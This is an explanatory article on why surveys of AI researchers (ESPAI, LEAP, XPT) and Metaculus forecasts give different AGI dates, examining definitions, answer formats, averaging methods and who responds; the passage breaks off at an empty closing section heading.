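# Why surveys of AI researchers and Metaculus forecasters give different dates for AGI

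## What the surveys and Metaculus say, and how each date is produced

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats people at nearly all kinds of mental work. There is no agreed test for it, and nobody can calculate when it will arrive, so the published dates are collected opinions. Many come from surveys of machine-learning researchers or from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The surveys have given a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2047 to 2061. In mid-2026, the corresponding date on Metaculus was November 2030. The two sources also use different definitions of what they are forecasting.

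Nearly all of these dates are medians. A person whose median year is 2047 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by 2047 as to arrive later or never. The median is taken from a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the probability that AGI has arrived by each year. The median is the year where the curve crosses 50%. The years where it crosses 25% and 75% enclose the middle half of the probability. They are useful because two forecasts with the same median can give very different probabilities of AGI within the next five years.

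### The researcher surveys

The main survey series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, led each time by Katja Grace. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace explains that the team writes individually to every author it can reach from a set of leading publication venues. Up to 2022, the team used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it expanded the list to six venues and wrote to around 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 answered. The team selects researchers for their recent papers, regardless of forecasting experience. The questions stay almost identical between editions, so the series is good for tracking changes of opinion.

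AI Impacts gets its headline date by asking researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, which it defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

Respondents don't draw a whole curve. Each one supplies three points on it, in one of two formats. With fixed probabilities, the survey names a probability and the respondent fills in the year. With fixed years it works the other way round: the survey names a year and the respondent fills in the probability. For the 2023 edition, AI Impacts then had to turn 1,714 such answers about HLMI into a single date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, separates the job into two steps:

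1. Fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers that start at zero today and climb towards certainty.
2. Combine the curves. AI Impacts takes their mean, year by year. If one person's curve stands at 80% in 2040 and another's at 10%, the combined curve stands at 45%.

The published date is the year in which the researchers' combined curve reaches 50%. It may not match any individual researcher's answer.

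In 2016 that year was 2061. In the 2022 edition, which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) dates to June to August of that year, 738 people responded and the answer was 2060. Six years of work in the field had moved the date by one year, a contrast that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quotes from the researchers' own paper on the next edition. Then it jumped. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives October 2023 as the field date, and the combined curve now crossed 50% in 2047, thirteen years earlier than a little over a year before. ChatGPT had come out in between. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint on the 2023 results, also reports a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, so the pooled opinion of researchers never ruled out an early arrival. (A sister question in the same survey, about every occupation instead of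 every task, produced 2116.)

Another survey often cited alongside these is a follow-up to the 2016 ESPAI, run in late 2019 by Zhang and others, a team linked to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It arrived at 2060, but AI Impacts points out that the team changed many of the questions, so the match with ESPAI's 2060 is partly luck.

AI Impacts ran the newest edition of its survey in December 2024 but did not post the results as a PDF until September 2026. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part, and that their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd adds that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. AI Impacts repeats its questions almost word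 for word, so that PDF is the place to look for a newer HLMI median than the 2047 figure people still quote, which is three years old.

### Metaculus

Anyone can join Metaculus, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and forecasters can revise their forecasts as often as they like. Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding when the event has happened. "The Metaculus AGI date" usually means the forecast for when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. That question has four conditions, one of which involves robotics. It opened on 23 August 2020 and can stay open until the end of 2199.

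Each forecaster on this question draws a full probability curve over possible dates. To form the community prediction, Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast, gives newer forecasts more weight than older ones, and averages the curves. The median is the date at which the averaged curve's cumulative probability reaches 50%. This arithmetic is similar to ESPAI's, but the timing is very different. ESPAI collects opinions over a few weeks and then not again for a year or more, while the Metaculus figure can move whenever somebody enters or changes a forecast. It can also move when most forecasters haven't updated, because old forecasts stay in the average with shrinking weight.

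The Metaculus median has moved by decades since 2020. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the 2020 median at 50 years away, or roughly 2070. A stored copy of the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* shows a median of 1 January 2032 on 22 December 2024, and a copy from February 2025 shows 4 April 2030. The median moved 21 months earlier in a matter of weeks, while the number of forecasters grew only from 1,437 to 1,499. It had moved later again by 26 February 2026, when Longterm Wiki, a site that keeps copies of such pages, recorded April 2033. The site's copy of 15 March shows September 2032.

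The latest reading dates from mid-2026, some time between 15 May and 26 July. Metaculus then showed a median of 8 November 2030, with the middle half running from 26 March 2028 to October 2036 and about 1,900 people contributing. Accurate quotations of "the Metaculus date" from February 2026 and from that summer would differ by more than two years. The summer figure predates the run of AI results in mathematics that Todd describes for September and October, so it is worth checking the live page before using the number.

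Metaculus also has an easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which people confuse with its general AI question. In mid-2026 its median was 3 September 2027, with a middle half from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. According to The Decoder, the date fell from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year, up to mid-2023. It then moved later, reaching 11 December 2026 by December 2024 and slipping another nine months over the next eighteen. Since mid-2023 it has moved later by a little more than half a year per year. Some of this shift is expected, because each month without a qualifying system rules out the earliest dates in everyone's forecast. The general AI question is the better one to compare with the researcher surveys, because HLMI sets a very high bar and the weakly general question sets a low one.

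### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A third source, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), helps separate the possible explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and studies what makes forecasts accurate, started LEAP in June 2025. ESPAI sends new invitations for each edition, while LEAP puts new questions to the same panel about once a month. The panel has 339 experts, including AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. It also includes a sample of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

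The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a two-part question about AGI, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, with AGI defined mainly as outperforming strong professionals at desk work at a reasonable cost. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it does. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

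Press reports are likely to drop the condition, but it changes the date. The 2050 date leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel does not reach such agreement this century. For the overall probability to be 50%, the conditional probability must be 62.5%, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. That is halfway between the 50% mark in 2050 and the 75% mark in 2065, so the experts' unconditional median is about 2057 if we treat the median answers as one person's. The Metaculus median needs no such correction because its curve already includes the possibility of a very late date or none. In February 2025, the community put only 1.7% beyond 2199.

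### Whether the surveys are only out of date

The simplest explanation for the whole disagreement is that the survey answers are out of date by the time people quote them. Researchers' date last moved by thirteen years in little more than a year, so a survey taken today might give a date close to Metaculus's. Comparing survey and Metaculus dates from the same month can test this.

In December 2024, the Metaculus forecast for AGI was the very end of 2031, and an earlier version of 80,000 Hours' review likewise recorded a 50% chance by 2031. That same month, ESPAI's respondents expected AI to make a major mathematical breakthrough in about 2054. HLMI covers every task, including mathematics, so a consistent respondent would date it no earlier than that. This is weak evidence that researchers did not yet expect HLMI in the early 2030s, because people don't answer surveys that consistently (2047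 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations is hard to defend as a single view), and because a system could meet the Metaculus conditions without proving anything new.

Spring 2026 allows a much better comparison. The Metaculus median was September 2032 in mid-March and November 2030 by the middle of the year, so it was probably between those dates when LEAP surveyed its experts over three weeks in April and May. LEAP's experts gave 2050. The gap is 17 to 20 years, and the true gap is larger because the LEAP date is conditional. The ranges don't overlap, since Metaculus forecasters gave a 75% chance of general AI by October 2036, while LEAP's experts gave only a 25% chance by 2039.

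The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists were following the news and expected fast progress, but they still put AGI around the middle of the century. The institute compared the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first and eighth waves of its survey, and found that on average both groups had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. The median expert also expected that by 2030 a model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours.

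LEAP's experts are a broader group than the paper authors surveyed for ESPAI, so their 2050 can't stand in for what machine-learning researchers would have said in 2026. The age of the earlier ESPAI surveys surely explains part of the gap between their dates and Metaculus's, especially for the 2060 figure. But opinions collected in the same season still differ by more than fifteen years, so most of the gap must come from what people were asked, how their answers were combined, or who they were.

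| Source | Field date | People asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 2061 (HLMI) |
| Zhang and others | Late 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | 2060 (HLMI, reworded) |
| ESPAI 2022 | June to August 2022 | 738 authors from two venues | 2060 (HLMI) |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 2047 (HLMI) |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | Over 1,000 authors | About 2054 (major open maths problem only) |
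| Metaculus, general AI | 22 December 2024 | 1,437 site users | 1 January 2032 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Mid-2026 | About 1,900 site users | 8 November 2030 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Mid-2026 | About 1,800 site users | 3 September 2027 |
| LEAP wave 8, experts | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | AI scientists, industry, economists, policy researchers | 2050 (if before 2100) |
| LEAP wave 8, superforecasters | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Forecasters with a strong tournament record | 2047 (if before 2100) |

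## Comparing the questions: how wording and averaging move the date

The questions behind these numbers describe six different events, though people quote all the numbers as dates for AGI. If researchers are dating a harder event than Metaculus forecasters are, the two groups could agree about how fast AI is progressing and still give different years. The form of the answer also affects the dates, and experiments in ESPAI show how much.

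### The six definitions

Alongside its HLMI question, ESPAI has a question about occupations that asks for the date of full automation of labour (FAOL). In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) wrote a new definition for the 2019 follow-up survey. Metaculus has separate conditions for each of its two questions, and LEAP has its own definition of AGI.

| Term | What AI must do | Physical work | Cost limit |
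|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (ESPAI) | Every task, better than human workers | Included | Cheaper than people |
| FAOL (ESPAI) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Included | Cheaper than people |
| Human-level machine intelligence (Zhang and colleagues) | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | Included | None |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Pass a hard Turing test, an exam benchmark, a coding benchmark and an assembly test | One model car | None |
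| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Pass an easier Turing test, a language test and a school maths exam, and learn a video game | None | None |
| AGI (LEAP) | Beat 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all desk work | Excluded | Five times the cost of people |

HLMI looks like the hardest of these to reach, because one task that machines can't do is enough to delay it. But it is more lenient in other ways. ESPAI tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible even if nobody adopts it. HLMI also doesn't require a single machine to do every task.

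The general AI question on Metaculus covers much less ground, but Metaculus requires one unified system to do everything on a fixed list:

1. Pass a two-hour Turing test, a conversation that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose the machine.
2. Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, with at least 75% in each.
3. Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt.
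4. Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, using a suitable robot body.

The word "unified" rules out four specialist programs packaged together. Metaculus explains, in a passage that the software researcher Andy Matuschak quotes, that the system should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam answer or report its progress while it builds the model.

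Leading models are already strong at exams and short programming problems, so the date probably depends on the Turing test and the model car. Neither measures economic usefulness. A company could sell a system that did every office job in the world, and the Metaculus question would still stay open if nobody had trained the system to pass as human or if nobody had run the test. The Metaculus question therefore requires less ability from AI than ESPAI does, but stricter proof of it.

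The weakly general question replaces the two-hour test with an older and easier Turing test, and it has no robotics requirement. Its other conditions are a test of common-sense language understanding, the maths section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam) and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

LEAP leaves out physical work and lets AI cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper. But LEAP sets a high standard for non-physical work. AI must be available to buy, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

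Short summaries often state these conditions loosely. The abstract of *Forecasting AI Progress* refers to "every or almost every task", which is much stricter than the 90% in the question the main sample answered. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up describes LEAP's AGI as beating "the top human performance", which is well above the 90th percentile. The research group Epoch AI warns that the forecasts in its combined AGI timeline are about slightly different things.

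The 2019 survey used an easier definition than the 2016 ESPAI but didn't get an earlier date. Zhang and colleagues dropped the cost condition, lowered the standard to the median worker and allowed AI to fail at up to a tenth of tasks. Their respondents gave 2060. When the team reprocessed the 2016 ESPAI answers with the same method, the date for HLMI, a much harder milestone, was 2058.

One result from the same survey points the other way. The team also asked people who had answered in 2016 the question again with the original HLMI wording, and the 49 usable answers gave a date of 2076, sixteen years later than the date for the easier definition. But the sample is small, and the same people had already given a slightly later date than average in 2016, at 2062.

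### Tasks, occupations and answer formats

FAOL should not come later than HLMI. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet in 2023 researchers put HLMI at 2047 and FAOL at 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so it is very unlikely that the gap arose because more sceptical people got the FAOL question.

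*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers some possible reasons without settling on one. Respondents may not see the two events as closely connected. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question also came after respondents had estimated dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then of an occupation they named as likely to be among the last automated.

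The order of the questions looks like a strong candidate for explaining the gap. Someone who has just picked the hardest job to automate and estimated that it will be automatable in 2100 can't sensibly say that all jobs will be automatable by 2050. The HLMI question doesn't prompt people to look for the hardest task. If that is what happened, 2116 is the more considered of the two answers, which weakens the case for quoting 2047.

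Nearly everyone quotes the 2047 date for HLMI, usually without the FAOL date. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* is a typical headline. Adamczewski checked the first twenty works that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. "Researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" is probably the most common misreading of the survey, which also supports a date in the next century.

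The second experiment in ESPAI varied the answer format. AI Impacts randomly gave half of the respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI. The combined curve reached 50% in 2057 (after 34 years) with fixed years and in 2040 (after 17 years) with fixed probabilities. The published date of 2047 blends the two.

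The raw answers show the same thing before any curve fitting. Asked when HLMI would be 50% likely, the median respondent wrote 20 years. Asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years, the median respondent wrote 30%, and the median only reached 50% at the 40-year mark. (ESPAI uses 10, 20 and 50 years for its other questions. The 40 got into the HLMI question by mistake in an early edition, and AI Impacts has kept it for consistency.)

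Zhang and colleagues also found this effect, reporting that fixed probabilities made timelines 57% shorter. However, their regression coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale, so the reduction is actually about 43%. They also warn that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they ran. ESPAI found the same pattern in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so there is little doubt that the effect is real.

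AI Impacts had test respondents think aloud as they worked through the questions, and it keeps several versions of some questions because earlier editions showed that phrasing affected the answers. Careless drafting is therefore an unlikely explanation for these effects. Many researchers may instead have no settled view of when HLMI will arrive and form one when surveyed, which would be more worrying. The 2023 paper counts these effects as evidence against the accuracy of the combined forecasts.

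### From three answers to one date

ESPAI's published date also depends on some arithmetic that respondents never see. Each of a person's three answers pairs a time *t* with a probability *p*. To fit the gamma curve *F*, AI Impacts picks the shape and stretch that make this sum as small as possible:

(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points exactly, so fitting one changes some respondents' answers. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor, but replacing them with curves that match every answer exactly hardly changed the combined result.

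The next step is to average everyone's probabilities for each year. Averaging the years instead would let a few answers of "never" dominate the result, because AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years. The average answer for when HLMI will be 90% likely is about 457,000 years, and four answers of "never" among the 875 people who had that format would be enough to produce it. Averaging probabilities limits the effect of any one answer, because each must be between 0% and 100%.

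The mean is still sensitive to a confident minority. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 70% and 90%. The mean is about 35% and the median is 10%. For later years the effect reverses, because most people approach certainty and a few holdouts pull the mean down. A median curve therefore starts lower and finishes higher than a mean curve, so it shows less uncertainty about the date.

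Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data uses medians, and it also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, on the grounds that they are two versions of one question. The results are very different from the familiar ones:

| Analysis of ESPAI 2023 | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
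| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's table has 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL, while the survey paper has 2116. The difference is too small to affect anything here.)

Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from adding the FAOL answers, rather than from switching from means to medians. When HLMI and FAOL are kept separate, Adamczewski's preferred method gives 50% dates very similar to the published ones. Zhang and colleagues also found little difference at the 50% mark. When they took the median of the two gamma parameters across respondents, the 2016 HLMI date moved only from 2061 to 2058. The averaging method matters much more for the early and late dates, so anyone quoting a 10% or 20% chance should check which method produced it.

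Adamczewski rates his confidence that medians are an improvement as "very low". He chose them mainly because taking the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of the years. His confidence in merging the two questions is "moderate". The 2073 result shows how far a defensible choice can move the headline date, but there is no particular reason to treat it as the researchers' real view.

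The published graphs show a narrow band around the combined curve, which represents uncertainty about the average due to the limited number of respondents. Readers can also mistake this band for the range of expert opinion, which is much wider. In the merged data, the middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%.

Averaging explains little of the gap between the surveys and Metaculus, which combines forecasts in much the same way. The 50% date for HLMI also barely changes under the other methods people have tried.

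### What LEAP's 2050 refers to

Unusually, LEAP asks when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. Its median date of 2050 is conditional on this happening before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Without that condition, the median is about 2057. An overall chance of 25% likewise corresponds to a conditional chance of 31.25% (0.3125 × 0.8 = 0.25), which is reached in about 2042, between the reported conditional dates of 2039 for 25% and 2050 for 50%.

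Both corrections treat the group's median answers as if they came from one person, but panelists' answers vary. An expert who puts the chance of agreement at 40% has no 50% date before 2100, while the date of an expert who puts it at 95% needs almost no correction. An exact figure would require each panelist's pair of answers, so 2057 is accurate to within a few years at best.

The agreement format has already led to a dispute over how to report results. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of that year. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a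 probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be nearly certain that the candidate will win.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, added that even a correctly worded probability would mix two beliefs. Suppose an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. The expert also thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really were rapid, and 20% of the time if it weren't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to having misread the question.

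The institute corrected its report, and its announcement *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid description. It defended the question's format, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the institute will be able to score a question about the panel's votes. That is reasonable, but the institute could easily have asked for the plain probability as well, as titotal suggested.

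The 2026 AGI question avoids the worst of this because it asks for the probability of a majority rather than a share of votes. The answers still combine beliefs about when AGI will appear with beliefs about when the panel will recognize it, which probably pushes the date later. People could easily argue for years about whether a system counts as AGI, and 2050 is the forecast date for the panel's agreement, which may come some time after the system appears. The published answers don't show how much delay the experts assumed.

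### How much of the gap wording can explain

Wording could explain much of the gap between ESPAI and Metaculus. If every respondent had received the fixed-probabilities format, the 2023 headline would have been 2040, within a decade of Metaculus's dates in the early 2030s. HLMI is also clearly harder to achieve than the Metaculus list, so a careful forecaster would date it some years later. But the 2019 survey suggests that researchers don't adjust their dates much when a definition gets easier, and FAOL shows that presentation can move the date decades later as well as earlier.

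LEAP is the better test, because its experts answered at about the same time as the Metaculus forecasters. LEAP's date is much later, even though it requires no robotics and Metaculus requires a robot that can build a model car. LEAP also asked its experts to give years, the format that produced earlier dates in ESPAI.

LEAP doesn't require a robot, but it sets a higher bar for desk work. Outperforming top professionals in every office occupation is much harder than passing exams and holding a convincing conversation, so someone could consistently expect the Metaculus system in 2031 and LEAP's AGI several years later. But the corrected gap is about 25 years. To attribute all of it to wording, one would have to believe that a system able to fool determined judges for two hours, write good code and assemble a complicated model from instructions would still be 25 years away from mastering office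 work and having the panel agree that it had. Some people do think progress could stall like that, but they would be disagreeing about how AI will develop as well as how to define AGI.

The gap may also have grown since the spring. A copy of the Metaculus page from after 10 November 2026 shows a date of 15 April 2030, about seven months earlier than the mid-2026 reading, under the same resolution criteria. As a rough judgement, differences in wording and answer format might account for a decade of the gap between the surveys and Metaculus. Most of the rest probably comes from differences between the people answering.

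## Checking who answered and what they were rewarded for

AI Impacts drew up a list of researchers and paid them to answer its survey. Metaculus forecasters find the AGI question themselves and answer it for points. Either method can produce a selection effect, where the people who answer think differently from the group they are taken to represent.

### The researchers who replied

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 responded, and critics often object that the other 85% might hold different views. Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that 15% is normal or better for such a large mailing, since an analysis of 199 earlier surveys suggests a rate of about 10%. Her comparison is fair, but a normal response rate doesn't rule out a skewed sample.

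Grace's evidence on who didn't respond is more useful. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so recipients had little information for deciding whether to take part based on their opinions. Few people quit after seeing the questions, and 95% of those who answered at least one finished the survey. Grace acknowledges that AI safety researchers are probably more eager than average to respond, but there are few of them. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive.

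The survey team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Most of the traits the team checked had no significant link with HLMI dates, although some comparisons used groups of only 36 to 65 people.

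The exception was region. People in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. The missing answers therefore make the published date too late, as Grace notes, but probably not by much. Researchers who studied in Asia gave about 39% of the HLMI answers that the paper sorts by region. At an average response rate they would have given about 46%, and adding seven percentage points of people who expect HLMI 11 years earlier would move the average by less than a year.

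Unmeasured differences could matter more, but they would have to be very large to close the gap with Metaculus. Respondents gave a date of 2047. If the dates are treated as simple averages, the 85% who didn't respond would have had to expect HLMI around 2029 for the true figure for all researchers to be 2032.

Lack of effort is a better reason to distrust the answers. AI Impacts offered each respondent $50 for finishing the survey, after a trial in which payment raised the response rate substantially. The whole survey took a median of about 16 minutes. Nobody scores the answers, so a researcher who worked out a careful date earned the same $50 as one who typed the first round number that came to mind. The 7.6% figure makes a sample full of AGI enthusiasts unlikely, but it also means few respondents had thought hard about the question before answering.

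Some critics suspect the survey team of slanting the results to please its funders. Grace answers that funding for this kind of survey has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which would make little sense if the team wanted a biased sample.

### The Metaculus crowd

80,000 Hours says Metaculus forecasters seem "unusually into AI", but it offers no data, and little is available. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025), which analyses Metaculus users' forecasts of an epidemic, notes that the site doesn't collect demographic information. Metaculus has surveyed its users, but its public summary of the results is about the features they want, such as multiple-choice questions.

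The Metaculus forecasters who answered the AGI question are probably more interested in AI than the rest of the site. The epidemic study puts the Metaculus community at about 15,000 forecasters, and only about 1,900 chose to answer the AGI question. People who find AI boring have little reason to do so. It is much harder to say how far this moves the date, because people who are interested in AI may also know more about it.

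AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The sample was not neutral. Most respondents came through the newsletter and the social network X, according to Epoch AI, and 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three-quarters put the chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

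Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Accounts differ on what they meant by it. Epoch AI quotes the ESPAI wording about every task and adds that it seemingly includes robotics, while the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Even the narrower definition requires far more mental ability than the Metaculus list. Yet the AI Digest date was about two years earlier than the Metaculus median in December 2024, and 17 years earlier than the ESPAI date for HLMI. The Metaculus crowd's timelines look much more like those of a group of AI enthusiasts than those of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

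### What Metaculus points reward

Metaculus bases its points on the log score. On a yes/no question, this is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. On a date question, the score uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual date instead of a probability. Forecasters do best on average by entering what they believe, and overconfidence is heavily penalized. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't.

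This encourages careful forecasting on a question that closes next month. But the AGI question runs from 2020 to 2199, and Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over that whole period. If a question resolves early, every remaining day counts as zero.

Suppose the system arrives on 15 April 2030, the most recent Metaculus median. The question will have been open for about 9.6 of its 179 years, or 5.4%. The best possible score on a date question, measured against a flat forecast, is +183. Under these rules, a forecaster who had held a nearly perfect forecast since the first day would score about +10.

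Only an early arrival can settle the question soon, so without the zeros people could gain by exaggerating the chances of one. The scoring therefore doesn't favour early dates, but it leaves very little to win.

Medals are even further off. According to its *Medals FAQ*, Metaculus groups questions by the period in which they are due to close, and keeps them in that group even if they close early, so the AGI question counts towards a medal for a period ending in 2199 or later.

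Forecasters can also easily score decently without thinking about AI, by copying the community prediction. Metaculus hides the prediction at the start of many tournament questions for this reason, but anyone joining the AGI question now can see the current median first. The 1,900 forecasters may therefore represent many fewer independent opinions. Metaculus also concedes, in an essay on its scoring choices, that time-averaging can lower the scores of people who have good judgement but forget to update their forecasts.

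The points system that Metaculus used until late 2023 gave forecasters even less incentive to think. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes critics' complaint that on many questions forecasters gained points even when they were as wrong as possible, so anyone who wanted points should have answered all of them.

Neither the researchers' $50 nor the forecasters' points depend much on getting the AGI date right, so differences in reward are a poor explanation for a gap of fifteen years or more. Differences between the people explain it better.

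### Good forecasters with late dates

In 2022, skilled forecasters outside Metaculus didn't give early dates for AGI, which suggests that the early Metaculus date isn't due to its users being better at forecasting than machine-learning researchers.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months that year, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) reports that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" to exist was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Only about 33 superforecasters and two dozen experts answered that question, and some of the experts specialised in other dangers, such as nuclear war. The median for the nine AI specialists was also 2046.

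The XPT definition differs slightly from the Metaculus one, although 80,000 Hours lists them as the same. According to a footnote in Hadshar's article, XPT replaced the model car with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so a system could qualify without a robot. That makes the XPT milestone easier than general AI on Metaculus and harder than weakly general AI. When XPT closed on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2040 for general AI and 2028 for weakly general AI. A Metaculus forecast for the XPT milestone would presumably have fallen between those dates, so the superforecasters' forecast was at least 20 years later.

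XPT used reciprocal scoring for forecasts that nobody could check for decades, rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters would say. The idea is that if the others are skilled and careful, their answer is the best available substitute for the truth, so the best way to predict it is to work out the truth yourself. But a forecaster who thinks everyone else is missing something has no incentive to forecast accordingly. This may have helped the superforecasters converge. The spread of their median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%. However, discussion within teams could have had the same effect, and reciprocal scoring rewards agreement on an early date as much as on a late one.

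A better objection is that XPT ended a month before ChatGPT came out. But in spring 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel still gave 2047 as their median year for AGI, assuming it arrives this century.

Skilled forecasters can give early dates too. Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters, had engaged much more with AI than the XPT superforecasters had, as 80,000 Hours points out. In January 2023, Samotsvety gave a 31% chance that a system would pass a demanding Turing test by 2030. Three months earlier, the XPT superforecasters had given their milestone about a 5% chance of arriving before 2035. ChatGPT's release explains some of the difference, and the definitions aren't identical. Still, both groups had excellent records on other subjects, and the group more interested in AI gave the much earlier date.

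The comparisons below change either the people or the milestone while keeping the other roughly fixed.

| Kept roughly the same | Changed | Medians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | ESPAI researchers (October 2023) and AI Digest participants (winter 2024–25) | 2047 and 2030 | 17 years |
| Metaculus-style list, October 2022 | XPT superforecasters and Metaculus users | 2060 and 2028–2040 | 20 to 32 years |
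| Metaculus-style list, October 2022 | XPT experts and Metaculus users | 2046 and 2028–2040 | 6 to 18 years |
| Metaculus users, October 2022 | General and weakly general AI | 2040 and 2028 | 12 years |
| Metaculus users, mid-2026 | General and weakly general AI | 2030 and 2027 | 3 years |

The 17-year difference for HLMI probably overstates the group effect, because the surveys were more than a year apart and the AI Digest question may have covered only cognitive tasks. The choice of milestone clearly matters too. In a survey after XPT, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AI able to fully and cheaply replace human labour (or transform the economy as much) would exist by 2070. But on Metaculus the difference between an easy and a hard milestone has shrunk to three years, so definitions are unlikely to explain most of the present gap.

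### What the groups disagree about

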